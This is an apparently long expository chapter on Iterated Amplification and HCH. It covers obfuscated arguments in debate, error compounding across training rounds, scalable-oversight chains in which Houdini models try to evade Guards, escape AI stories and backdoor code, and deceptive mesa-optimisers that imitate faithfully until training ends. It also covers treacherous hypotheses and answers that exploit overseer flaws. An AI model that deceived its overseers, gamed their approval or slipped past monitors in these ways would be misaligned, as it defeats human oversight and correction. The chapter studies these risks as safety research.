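Checking can fail even when the people doing it are honest and capable. Beth Barnes and Christiano found this while working on debate, a proposal closely related to Iterated Amplification. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes gave the example of choosing a destination. Two models each propose one and criticise the other's proposal, and a human judge decides who wins.

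Debaters also split their arguments into small steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even a short AI computation can become too long to write out when each step must be simple enough for a human to judge. The debaters therefore follow one path through the steps until they reach a disagreement the judge can settle, as in Christiano's game about a single pixel.

This works only if the honest debater can find the disputed step. In tests with human judges and debaters, Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*, 2020) found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They had no solution and thought it might be an important limitation of both debate and Iterated Amplification.

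For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that 8,633 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a divisor between 2 and its square root, which is just under 93. So she splits her claim into ten smaller ones: there is no divisor from 2 to 10, none from 11 to 20, and so on, ending with 91 and 92. Nine of these are true, but the claim about 81 to 90 is false, because 8,633 is 89 × 97. Her opponent can find the false claim in a few minutes with a calculator and win.

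Now suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its divisors, so both debaters know her claim is false. But no known method would find a divisor in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, so neither knows which of her smaller claims is wrong. If she has made a thousand of them, her opponent can only pick one at random, and 999 times out of 1,000 he will challenge a true one and lose.

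In this case, the honest debater could show the judge the quick test instead. For other questions, he may have no such shortcut. The judge also can't let him win just for insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about any long, correct argument.

HCH might run into the same problem even if nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Suppose its members can't work out directly whether a transit plan is affordable, so they search for an argument in which every step looks sound. They find one with a thousand steps, and a thousand copies check one step each. One step is false, but it looks like all the others. Each copy is right to be 99.9% confident in his step, and approves it. The person at the top receives a thousand approvals and accepts a false conclusion. More time wouldn't help if even the whole tree working together can't find the flaw.

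### Giving each step a probability

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a way to make hiding a flaw less useful. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each part is true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then chooses one of these estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

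In the version with ten smaller claims, if neither debater knows which one is false, the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover chooses will be true 90% of the time, so she can't expect to gain by complaining that the estimate is too low. Yet ten independent claims that are each 90% likely have only a 35% chance of all being true, so the judge has no good reason to accept that the number is prime. Hiding the flaw among more steps doesn't help much, because a thousand claims at 99.9% each would have only a 37% chance of all being true.

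A prover who knew where the flaw was could complain about the estimates for the true claims, but then her choices would depend on something the estimator could also learn to recognise. The proof makes this precise using computational indistinguishability, meaning that no computation of a limited size can tell two cases apart much better than by guessing. If the prover splits a claim into q parts and hides another flaw in the next round, the estimator's probability is off by at most 1/q². With a hundred parts, these errors would add up to at most 1%.

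This protection also limits an honest prover. Her arguments receive uncertain estimates too, so she is guaranteed to be able to win only if they are stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion. A mathematical proof that needs all of its thousand steps isn't stable. If the estimator assigns each step a 99.9% probability of being correct and treats the steps as independent, it assigns the whole proof only a 37% probability, even if every step is correct. An argument that draws on many separate pieces of evidence can do better, since it doesn't depend entirely on any one of them. We don't know how many important questions have stable arguments.

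The theorem shows that good strategies exist, but training might not find them. One researcher who was impressed by the formal work thought the paper's title was a little misleading, because the result shouldn't substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions. He wanted to see experiments alongside the theory.

HCH could borrow part of the idea by having members report probabilities instead of approvals. The person at the top would then receive a thousand estimates of 99.9% and could work out that the whole argument was weak. But all the estimates would come from copies of the same person, and HCH has no opponent rewarded for finding bad estimates.

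### Trees of language models

Language models make larger experiments possible because nobody has to recruit a person for every question. Ought tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The researchers trained it to split questions such as "Where does the river that begins at Shannon Pot end?" Their system searched Google for each part and combined the results, and it answered about 30% of the questions correctly. They also gave GPT-2 estimation problems, such as estimating the number of cells in a tiny frog, which can be done by dividing the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. GPT-2's steps matched a human's 15% of the time.

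In 2021, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, until it had one summary of the book. People provided examples and compared the model's attempts without having to read the entire book. Readers who knew the books gave about 5% of the summaries a score of six out of seven, similar to the average score for summaries written by people, and about 15% a score of five. Many of the summaries read more like lists of events than coherent accounts, as one would expect if the method preserved the passages better than the connections between them.

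More recent systems let the model decide how to split its task. In *Recursive Language Models*, from late 2025, Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab store a long text outside the model. The model can write programs to search the text, cut it up and send pieces to other model calls. This resembles HCH with pointers to data. They test the method with GPT-5 on OOLONG, a benchmark that requires classifying and counting many entries in a long text, and on a harder version that asks about pairs of entries.

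| System | OOLONG | Version with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 44% | Less than 0.1% |
| GPT-5 with programs but no further model calls | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-5 with programs and further model calls | 56.5% | 58% |

The further calls helped on both tasks, but most of the improvement on pairs came from letting GPT-5 process the text with programs. In a 2026 revision, the researchers also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to work this way and reported that it improved on the original model by an average of 28.3%.

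These results are better than those Ought got from people, but the problem was easier. The texts are very long, but each piece is fairly simple, so the problem is more like adding a long list of numbers than discovering general relativity. The main experiments also used only one level of further calls, so the tree was much shallower than the ones Christiano had in mind.

A good score doesn't show whether a tree of people would succeed either. One call to GPT-5 can draw on more knowledge of calculus than a person could learn in a day, so the system may do well because each call is already capable. Conversely, a model may split a problem badly where Saunders's trained and carefully instructed Bob would split it well. To test factored cognition fairly, researchers would have to restrict what each call is given and choose problems that a single call can't solve even with the whole text in its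 context. They would also need to look at how the tree reached its answers, because benchmark scores don't distinguish careful reasoning from a search for something that looks right.

However, trees of model copies are well suited to testing the replies to Wentworth, because the copies are identical, more can easily be added, and designers can write one procedure for all of them. If these trees kept losing important context even with a good procedure, office politics couldn't be the explanation.

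## What does training approximate, and how do errors build up?

The second half of Saunders's split is the claim that the trained model stays close to HCH. But imitative training compares each model only with an overseer who consults the previous model, and that overseer gives the same answers as HCH only if every earlier round of training went perfectly.

### Copying an overseer who relies on the model

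The target of this process is HCHᴾ, which Christiano called "totally different" from algorithm P's direct prediction of HCH. A small mistake in the addition example shows why they differ.

Suppose A_0 has learned to add every pair correctly except 9 and 2, for which it gives 10. In the next round, H splits 9, 2, 6 and 4 into pairs, receives 10 and 10, and answers 20, so A_1 learns to output 20. In the following round, H adds 17 and 20, and A_2 learns to output 37. A_1 and A_2 both have zero training loss because they copied their overseers exactly, but HCH_2 would have output 38.

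The target for a predictor of HCH itself would be 38. The predictor might output 38 even if it had never seen anyone add 9 and 2, because it could infer 11 from everything else it had learned about arithmetic. Developers could train it on sums of eight numbers by gathering seven people and recording their answers, but they could not do this for the deep trees where the method would be most useful.

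The target of training also depends on how H gets help. If H can ask only one helper one question, perfect training leads to a single line of people instead of a tree. If H has no helpers, only a growing collection of facts, the result is nothing like HCH.

Even when training has the right target, the trained model does not contain HCH's tree, and Zhu wrote that no agent in the process ever thinks like HCH. The closest resemblance is during amplification, when several copies of a model divide up a task. Zhu said he was still confused about the sense in which HCH would approve of the trained model's thinking.

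In Christiano's best case, HCHᴾ would be as capable as P allows and would still reflect the human's considered judgment. He saw some tension between these hopes, because a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to serve that human's interests. He left open whether a prudent person could achieve both.

### More than one solution

HCH is defined in terms of itself. It is a fixed point, meaning that a human, H, who can consult HCH gives the same answers as HCH does. Some definitions of this kind have many solutions. Suppose H, when asked whether a bridge is safe, always passes the question on unchanged and repeats the reply. Then a tree in which everyone says "yes" and a tree in which everyone says "no" both fit the definition.

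The commenter who had asked Christiano about the ten-level tree also raised a worse possibility, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving it as their own answer. A tree in which everyone sends this answer satisfies the definition of HCH just as well as one in which everyone answers sensibly. The commenter asked whether an approximation would lead to the right solution.

Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique definition if questions keep leading to sub-questions without end. If one of the solutions is bad, he said, "you need to do work to rule it out", and he wouldn't count on a training method finding the good one without that work.

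Cutting the tree off at a fixed depth partly removes the circularity, because each level then determines the answers of the one above it. Training in separate rounds follows the same order. But it would be more efficient to train one model continuously and let it help its own overseer, which makes the process circular again. Christiano warned in 2017 that such a model might settle into manipulating its feedback, which would then reward more manipulation. H could sometimes answer without consulting the model, or consult an older version of it, but both precautions partly restore the separate rounds.

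Christiano and colleagues trained a single model continuously in their 2018 experiments, and one of their tasks involves a circular question. The model is given a network of 64 points joined by one-way links and has to find the first point on the shortest route from x to y. The hand-written H starts by asking the model that same question. If H simply repeated the reply, the model could keep giving a bad answer forever. Instead, H finds a second candidate, either by asking again or by picking one of x's neighbours at random. H then looks up whether both candidates are linked to x. If they are, it asks the model for each one's distance to y and returns the closer one, so a better first step can replace a worse one.

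That safeguard works because H can look up the links and get a true answer. If the question is whether a transit plan serves the public well, there's no list to check, and a person who has read the universal answer won't look for a second candidate.

### Where approval leads

Approval-based training produces a tree in which humans alternate with approval-seeking models. Each model gives the answer that the humans and models below it would rate highest, which may not be the answer HCH would approve of most, because HCH never does the scoring. In the first round H scores alone, so A_0 learns to give the answers that most impress an unaided person. In the second round H scores A_1's answers after consulting A_0, which has already been trained to give impressive replies.

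For example, A_1 proposes a cheap transit plan, and H asks A_0 whether the cost estimate includes the tunnels. In an imitative tree, A_0 gives the reply a person would have given, which might be "I'm not sure". Here A_0 gives whatever reply scores best with someone who knows nothing about tunnels, which may well be a confident yes. H then approves the plan for a bad reason. Hubinger worried about this kind of gaming in max-HCH.

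One way to turn approval back into imitation is to have H write an answer before seeing the model's, then score how close the two are. Hubinger doubted that this would work, because reading the model's answer before scoring it could change what H counts as close.

Saunders, posting as William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, argued that imitation and approval are less different than they look. Let Y be a question and let M₂ be the amplified overseer. The imitation method he described draws many possible answers, asks M₂ how good each one is, keeps the best, and trains the model to produce it. The approval method draws an answer from the model and makes it more likely in proportion to its score from M₂. With perfect distillation and unlimited computing power, both methods end at the same answer, the one that maximises

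M₂("How good is answer X to Y?")

over every possible X.

Shah and Wei Dai both objected that the first method isn't imitation. Shah said real imitation would train the model on a record of the overseer answering many questions. Wei Dai added that if the overseer deliberately searches only a little, for safety, the model should copy that restraint. Saunders replied that he had in mind a human who may do anything, including run a search over all possible answers. If H works that way, a perfect copy of H will give the answers the search finds, so imitation differs from approval only if H's instructions restrict such searches.

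Wei Dai then asked what happens if some answers get high scores by exploiting a flaw in the overseer, not by being good. If training goes on long enough, the model will produce one of them. The high score makes the model more likely to give that answer again, which earns another high score, until the model gives it nearly every time. Saunders agreed, and thought that imitation had the same problem. He hoped that the overseer could evaluate answers more carefully as the number of samples grew, or could reject many decent answers to avoid accepting a bad one. He put both hopes "in the IOU status".

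Wei Dai also suggested quantilization, which means choosing at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted source's answers instead of taking the single best. If one in a million of the source's answers is an attack and the method picks from the top 1%, it picks an attack at most one time in 10,000, even if every attack scores higher than every honest answer. That is a hundred times the source's rate, but a maximiser would pick an attack every time in that case. Quantilization's honest answers are also worse than the best ones available. Christiano has said that a similar idea, keeping the trained model close to an imitation, is tricky but may help. He thought developers would have to fix the overseer's flaws anyway, because searching for the highest-scoring action is too useful to give up. Wei Dai answered that an overseer would at least search more safely than a training process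 does, because the overseer knows the situation and can decide how many candidates to try.

### How errors grow from round to round

Under imitation, errors can build up even if nobody exploits anything. Let e_n be the chance that A_n's answer differs from HCH_n's in a way that matters. Suppose H asks two subquestions each time and always acts the same way given the same question and replies.

A_n can then go wrong in two ways. It may fail to copy its overseer, which happens with probability at most δ. Or it may copy faithfully an overseer who was already wrong because of a bad reply from A_(n−1). Each of the two replies is bad with probability at most e_(n−1), and a bad reply spoils the overseer's answer with probability c. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

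e_n ≤ δ + 2c·e_(n−1), with e_0 = δ

Replacing e_(n−1) with its own bound, and so on down to e_0, gives

e_n ≤ δ × (1 + 2c + (2c)² + ... + (2c)ⁿ)

If each round adds an error of one in a thousand (δ = 0.001), the bound depends heavily on c.

| Round (n) | Every bad reply spoils the answer (c = 1) | Half do (c = 0.5) | One in five does (c = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.0016 |
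| 5 | 0.063 | 0.006 | 0.0017 |
| 8 | 0.511 | 0.009 | 0.0017 |
| 9 | More than 1 | 0.010 | 0.0017 |

With c = 1, the sum in the brackets is 2^(n+1) − 1, which is also the number of people in HCH_n. The bound is then the same as if everyone in the tree had their own chance δ of making a fatal mistake, and by the ninth round it exceeds 1, so it is uninformative. With c = 0.2, the bound stays below 0.0017 however many rounds there are. The bound levels off if c is below 0.5 and keeps growing if c is 0.5 or more. At c = 0.5, a bad reply spoils the answer only half the time, but each answer draws on two replies, so errors pass up the tree without shrinking and each round adds another δ.

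That threshold falls as H asks more subquestions. If H asks ten, as in the tree Christiano and his commenter discussed, errors stay bounded only if fewer than one in ten bad replies spoils the answer. With ten subquestions and c = 1, the bound is 0.111 at n = 2 and above 1 at n = 3.

The value of c depends on the problem. In the addition example it is practically 1, because any wrong subtotal makes the total wrong unless two mistakes cancel. In the house search it may be tiny, since misjudging one feature of one neighbourhood rarely changes which house ranks first. H can also lower c by checking that replies make sense before using them.

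The safety bound depends on the total error, e_n, because its ε measures distance from HCH, while δ measures only distance from the latest overseer. If developers want e_10 to be one in a million and c is 1, δ must be no more than about one in two billion in each round. If c is 0.2, δ can be as large as six in ten million.

The bound assumes that δ holds on the questions H asks in the tree, but developers measure δ during training on questions they chose. If H asks about tunnel ventilation and the model has seen only questions about bus routes, the error on that subquestion could be any size, and the bound doesn't cover it. A bad reply may also lead H to ask follow-up questions that HCH would never have asked, on which the model is even less reliable. This makes a spoiled answer more likely, so it raises c.

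The calculation also assumes that two bad replies together are at most twice as likely to spoil the answer as one. This can fail if H catches mistakes by comparing replies. A single bad reply stands out next to a good one, so c may be low. But both replies come from the same model, so they may contain the same mistake, in which case H will see no disagreement and will almost certainly accept it.

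Christiano has acknowledged the same difficulty for intentions. He argued in 2017 that each model in the sequence would be benign if its overseer was. He added that an agent may be benign only with high probability, and that the probability of failure may grow exponentially over the rounds. Amplification would then have to reduce that probability as well as preserve good intentions. Reliability amplification is meant to reduce the probability of failure, provided that the copies don't all fail on the same questions.

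### What the 2018 experiments measured

Christiano and colleagues used five toy tasks for which a program can compute the correct answers, so a trained model's answers can be compared with them, which is rarely possible.

| Task | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a shuffle of 64 items up to 63 times | Ask for half as many shuffles, then for the same number again from there | 7,000 |
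| Find the value of a variable defined by other variables | Look up the definition, then ask for each variable in it | 6,000 |
| Add up a function over strings that fit a pattern | Fill the first open digit with 0, then with 1 | 10,000 |
| Find the label of the group that a point belongs to | Ask for a point nearer to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Ask for the first step, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |

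The model and H′, the stand-in for H, learned at the same time. H could also ask primitive questions, such as where a single shuffle sends a given item, and always got the true answer. The model started on problems of size 8 and moved to larger ones, towards 64, each time it predicted at least 85% of the training answers. Producing those answers roughly doubled the computation per question compared with direct training.

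Errors built up with depth, and they came from two sources. The researchers tracked accuracy on the shuffling task separately for each depth and found that the model was always less accurate than the overseer it was copying. The overseer, in turn, was slightly less accurate at each depth than the model was one level down, because it needed several correct replies from the model to give one correct answer.

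In this task c is almost 1 because a shuffle never sends two items to the same place. If the first half of the shuffles ends at the wrong item, doing the second half correctly can't lead to the right one. Shuffling two or three times needs no help from the model, and shuffling 32 to 63 times is four levels further up. A copying error of one in a thousand per level could therefore produce an error of up to 3.1% at the top. The method worked well because the copying errors became small and there were few levels.

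Continuous training also helped. In the addition example, the mistake about 9 + 2 was permanent because A_0 had stopped learning. If the same model keeps learning at every level, it can correct the 10 to 11. H will then produce 21 and 38, and the model will learn those answers instead. Only the errors that remain at the end of training have to be small.

Most of the assumptions behind the error bound held by design. The researchers chose the training questions so that every subquestion had a reasonable chance of appearing in training. In the pattern task, they picked the number of open digits at random from one to six. If they had trained the model only on patterns with six open digits, H would have asked it about patterns with five, which it had never practiced. The shuffling questions started from random items, so even an error led to a question of a familiar kind.

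Real questions don't come with a list of everything H might ask. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the designer would have to construct a suitable distribution, starting from the questions people care about. That distribution also determines how the model divides its limited capacity, since time spent on one kind of question leaves less for others. Without a program that computes the right answers, developers could still measure how well each model copied its overseer, but not how far the whole sequence had drifted.

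### When the overseer outgrows the model

So far we have assumed that δ is the same in every round, but it may well rise. The overseer gets more capable with each round, while the model stays the same size. At some point, H with thousands of calls to the model may give answers that no model of that size can learn to give in one call.

According to Wei Dai's summary of an email discussion, Christiano saw a big problem for imitative amplification. Once the overseer is more capable than the model, approximating HCH as closely as possible wouldn't lead to good results without a rather sophisticated idea of what "close" means. Dai offered this as part of the reason Christiano and Ought moved from imitation to approval.

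Christiano's *Against mimicry* gives the example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, taking about three seconds, and knocks over the pile the other 5% of the time. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds, and it can knock them over just as the person does.

By several natural measures, the robot that imitates the person most closely is one that always fails. It does the same thing as the person in 5% of trials, while a robot that always stacks slowly never does, because the person never stacks slowly. The robot that always fails is also the hardest to tell apart from the person. Total variation distance is a slightly better measure because it doesn't favor the robot that always fails over one that fails 5% of the time and stacks slowly otherwise. But it is 0.95 for both, so it gives no reason to prefer the useful robot.

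An overseer might similarly produce an excellent analysis of a transit plan 95% of the time and give up the other 5%. A model that can't produce the analysis might learn to give up every time, which would be harmless. Or it might learn to copy the analysis's length and tone but get the reasoning wrong, which would be worse because people would act on it. People like imitation because the copy supposedly never does anything the original wouldn't do. *Against mimicry* rejects that guarantee for any learner that can't match its target. It adds that we shouldn't want the guarantee, since it would rule out stacking blocks slowly, which the person in the example never does.

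One could instead train the robot to maximise a rater's score for how well it reproduces the intended behaviour. Slow stacking would then score well. Christiano considered this response sensible and the only one that anyone really understood at the time, but it brings back the approval-seeking models.

Wei Dai proposed that the overseer should hold back, as a teacher does with a child. The overseer could give gradually harder answers, ease off when the model stopped learning, and look for another way to do the task that the model could learn. He got no reply on this point.

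Christiano had already described something similar in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. Hugh, a human, and Arthur, an AI, both attempt a task, and a second AI called Eva guesses who made which attempt. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh always completes the task, but in a way that might pass for Arthur's work. In the blocks example, Hugh would slow down to ten seconds so that Arthur could copy him. The game doesn't reward Arthur for results in the outside world, so Christiano thought a carefully engineered catastrophe was much less likely than under maximisation.

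This works only for tasks that both can do in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, they have no way of moving in common. Eva must be able to tell success from failure, and Hugh must understand her well enough to know what would fool her. The abilities that Hugh and Arthur share may also be much weaker than either's own, so the training would need further rounds of amplification to get beyond them. Christiano was less sure how often that would work here.

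An overseer who simplifies answers to make them learnable for a model follows a different policy from one who answers as well as possible. Training then approximates a different HCH, a tree of people who all simplify their answers. That tree may be less capable, and an argument that the original tree was safe doesn't automatically cover it. For example, people in the tree might leave out a warning because the model can't learn when to give it, even though safety depended on that warning.

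### Chains of overseers

A sequence of models in which each one oversees its successor can also fail because one of them is working against its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such chains would hold. They had language models play games in which a Guard tries to catch or stop a Houdini, a model with instructions to get past it. Each model got an Elo rating in each role, the kind of rating that chess players have. A Guard rated E_G beats a Houdini rated E_H with probability

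p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

so equal ratings mean an even contest, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. The researchers then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models answered better.

With those curves, they could calculate what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then became trusted and oversaw the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances for each step.

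Smaller steps make each contest easier for the Guard but add more contests that Guards must win. Suppose the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, each point of general ability adds one point in the game, and the game favours Guards by 400 points when both players are equally able. Overseeing the final model in one step then has a 50% chance of success. With two steps, the Guard has a 200-point advantage in each contest and wins 76% of the time, so Guards win both contests 58% of the time. The chance of winning every contest falls to 52% with four steps and 31% with ten. When the game favours the Houdini, a single step appears to be best.

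Engels and colleagues calculated the best possible chain for four real games, using the ratings they measured and a gap of 400 points in general ability.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance that the whole chain holds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
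| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The figures fall further as the gap grows. A judge who tossed a coin would pick the right side half the time, so the result for Debate is less encouraging than it looks. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more from greater capability than Guards did, mainly because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked. They were no better at hiding the working ones.

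Engels and colleagues did not run these chains. They measured single contests and multiplied the results, which assumes that the steps are independent. They noted that real steps may depend on one another in ways that make errors grow faster or slower. For example, one compromised model in the middle of a chain could approve every dangerous model after it. The Houdinis were also ordinary models following a prompt, and they may behave quite differently from a model that acquired a hostile goal in training.

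The researchers list Iterated Amplification among the methods their work bears on, but their Guards faced the stronger model without the help that amplification is meant to provide, which is a human coordinating many copies of the Guard. If that help raised a Guard's rating by 200 points in every contest, the chance of success at a single step in the even example would rise from 50% to 76%, and the ten-step chain would succeed about 68% of the time instead of 31%. Researchers would have to play the same games with amplified Guards to find out how much amplification actually raises the rating.

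## Could a model match HCH in training and still be unsafe?

A model can copy its overseers almost perfectly on every question developers test and still behave quite differently from HCH on an untested question. It may have a quirk that ordinary questions never trigger, or it may have learned a goal other than imitation and imitate only because doing so has served that goal so far. A model that learns by weighing explanations of its training data may also come to favour one in which someone with their own plans supplies the data.

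### Odd answers to unusual questions

Yudkowsky doubted that training a system to do something produces a system that does exactly that. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, makes many small adjustments to reduce the network's errors. He expected the trained network to fit most of the examples but to have "weird squiggles" close to them. He was thinking of adversarial examples, such as photographs altered to fool an image classifier. These almost never occur by accident, so a classifier can get them wrong and still have an excellent test score.

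Squiggles, like attacks on people, turn up much more often in a search for the highest-scoring answer. If A_2 wildly overrates transit plans with a certain odd layout, and one plan among a thousand has that layout, the search will pick it, even though the people in HCH might not have overrated it.

Amplification gives squiggles more chances to do damage, because a single question can lead to thousands of calls to the model, and many of the subquestions come from other calls rather than a person. A squiggle can also be passed on to later models, as the mistake about 9 + 2 was in the addition example. In a related point, Yudkowsky thought that although gradient descent has no preferences about the network it adjusts, we couldn't assume the same of a capable AI that helps to train its successor.

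But H can ask the same question twice in different words. If a squiggle depends on the exact wording, the two replies will disagree and H can investigate.

Yudkowsky didn't think developers could get rid of squiggles with any amount of computing power they could afford. He expected long and miserable debugging, and said that in a world where Christiano's plan worked smoothly, generative adversarial networks (pairs of networks in which one makes fakes and the other tries to spot them) would have worked the first time anyone tried them. Christiano pointed out that the inventor of these networks said he got them working the night he thought of them.

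His more serious reply was that the method doesn't have to work the first time, because developers can experiment on small systems whose failures do little harm. He compared the work to writing a cryptography library, which is troublesome at first but can later be made more secure just by using longer keys. He gave alignment a better than one in three chance of being this kind of problem, and thought Yudkowsky was more than 90% sure it wasn't. Neither offered a measurement to support these estimates. The comparison also assumes that squiggles in a small model resemble those in a large one. If they don't, the early experiments might not help developers fix the large model.

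### A goal that happens to produce good imitation

A trained model might have an objective of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger and four co-authors, defines a mesa-optimiser as a trained model that searches for whatever best achieves some objective. The paper examines when training will produce such a model and what its objective will be. Gradient descent selects the model for low training loss, but the model's own objective may be something else that led to low loss on the training questions.

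For example, A_2 might have learned to give answers that H finds easy to accept. In training, these are usually the answers H would have written, so A_2 looks like a good imitator. But if a user later asks about a plan with a serious but confusing flaw, A_2 would leave out the flaw. Developers could detect this by asking more questions like that one.

Deception would be much harder to find. A deceptive imitator would contain a planner with a long-term goal. The planner would know that it is in training and that gradient descent will change it if it imitates badly, so it would imitate well until training ends and then pursue its goal. This model would have the same training loss as a faithful imitator, so the loss would not favor the faithful one.

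In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) give two main reasons why they don't find this story plausible. The first is that the planner doesn't need the beliefs the story requires. Its only useful job is to help produce a prediction, so it can treat the computation of that prediction as its whole world. A view in which its outputs change its parameters and later affect people on Earth is more complicated and explains nothing it has observed.

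Cohen and Hutter's second reason is that the planner couldn't stop training from removing it. Some part of the network must work out what the human would do. During training, the planner just approves that part's output every time, which adds nothing useful, so gradient descent should gradually repurpose the planner's parameters. They don't call this argument conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. If the same parameters both imitate the human and run the planner, the planner might take longer to disappear.

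Amplification weakens the first reason. An ordinary imitator learns from a record of what people did, and its outputs don't change that record. In Iterated Amplification, the record consists of what H wrote after consulting the model. If A_1 outputs that a bridge is safe, H's answer will reflect that and then become training data. The data therefore contain evidence that the model's outputs affect people and, through them, later training targets. A planner that took this into account would predict H better than one that treated each computation as isolated from the rest of the world.

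In Hubinger's example, a model with the goal of predicting well in future might give H simpler and less useful replies, because a person who receives simple replies is easier to predict. Its training loss would fall while it drifted away from HCH. Ordinary training adjusts the model only towards the current answer and doesn't directly reward it for making later answers easier to predict, so this would happen only if the model had acquired that goal for some other reason.

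Hubinger wants models to be myopic, meaning that they choose their outputs by some fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH's answer, and give no weight to the consequences. A myopic model wouldn't deceive, because deception requires giving up something now for a later benefit. Hubinger also thinks it may be easier to check whether a model is myopic than whether it is deceptive, particularly since a deceptive model would try to hide the evidence.

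### Hypotheses that wait for their moment

The last route could affect even an ideal predictor, so it doesn't depend on any defect of gradient descent. Such a predictor has a list of hypotheses about where its data come from. It gives each one a starting weight, usually larger for simpler hypotheses, and multiplies that weight by the probability the hypothesis gave to the observed data. Hypotheses that predict badly soon have almost no weight.

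Now suppose one hypothesis predicts exactly what the human would write until some important moment, and then predicts something harmful. Until that moment it makes the same predictions as the true hypothesis, so the data multiply both weights by the same amounts:

weight of treacherous hypothesis now / weight of true hypothesis now = their ratio at the start

If treacherous hypotheses start with a thousand times the weight of the true one and match its predictions in training, they will still have a thousand times its weight after a billion more observations of the same kind.

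Christiano suggested in 2016 how a treacherous hypothesis might get a large starting weight. A simple set of physical laws could give rise to intelligent beings who want to influence other worlds. They might guess that somebody is running a predictor whose hypotheses include their universe as a source of its data. They would then broadcast data like those the predictor has received, and insert a well-timed error. The hypothesis "these data come from such beings" is short to state, so a predictor that gives simpler hypotheses more weight might give this one a large weight.

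Cohen and Hutter reply that this hypothesis includes an unnecessary step. The beings would have to choose which world to imitate, perhaps by picking at random among worlds that are important and easy to exploit. A predictor could instead use the hypothesis that its data come directly from a random world of that kind. This explains the data equally well without the beings, so it should be simpler. They add that if the hypothesis with the beings were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives too.

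The same issue came up in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post by Cohen and his co-authors. Cohen thought that a treacherous hypothesis has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it, so it should take more bits to describe than the truth alone. One commenter answered that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, because a short program can generate a very long one and then run it. If a model of a human takes a trillion bits to describe, the commenter wouldn't be surprised if the honest version took 100 bits more than a treacherous one. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's starting weight, so the truth would start at a disadvantage of about 10^30 to 1.

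Nobody has computed these weights for a real system, and a neural network isn't an ideal predictor with a list of hypotheses. Hubinger thought most of the danger comes from the ways gradient descent differs from such a predictor. But the argument shows that even perfect statistical reasoning wouldn't guarantee a safe imitator.

### Asking the human when unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator to withstand such hypotheses by consulting the demonstrator, the person it imitates, when plausible hypotheses disagree. The imitator considers every hypothesis with enough weight, as set by a parameter α. Its probability of taking each action is the lowest that any of them assigns to that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator consults the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

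Suppose the imitator has to say yes or no to a plan and has three hypotheses about what the demonstrator would say. The first, which is true, is that the demonstrator says yes 70% of the time. The second is that the demonstrator says yes 60% of the time. The third is treacherous. It has matched the demonstrator so far but now predicts with certainty that the demonstrator will say no.

| Hypotheses taken seriously | Imitator says yes | Imitator says no | Imitator asks |
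|---|---|---|---|
| The first two | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| All three | 0% | 30% | 70% |

The treacherous hypothesis can't make the imitator say no by itself more than 30% of the time, because the true hypothesis is also in the set and allows no more than that. It does have some effect. The demonstrator says no in 30% of the cases where the imitator asks, so the total chance of a no rises from 30% to 51%. In general, if d is the demonstrator's own probability of an action and q is the chance of asking, then

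chance of the action ≤ d + q × d ≤ 2d

as long as the true hypothesis stays in the set. A single answer that the demonstrator would never give stays impossible, and a rare one becomes at most twice as likely. Over many answers the increases can multiply, so the main work of the paper is to show that the imitator asks less and less often and that events which were very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely.

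In a toy example, the imitator recommended restaurants to three clients, who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. It began with about half a million hypotheses about the demonstrator. In twenty runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left.

The guarantees for harder problems are far weaker. If there are a million equally likely hypotheses and two possible actions, and α is a thousandth of each hypothesis's weight, the true hypothesis stays in the set with a probability of at least 99.9%. But the theorem that limits how often the model asks then only shows that the cubes of the asking probabilities add up to less than about 5 × 10^34. Cohen and colleagues consider the bound's dependence on these values unfortunate and don't know whether it can be improved. They also acknowledge that the method requires the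 true description of the demonstrator to be on the list of hypotheses, which is often unrealistic, and that somebody has to choose α well without knowing how much weight the true hypothesis starts with.

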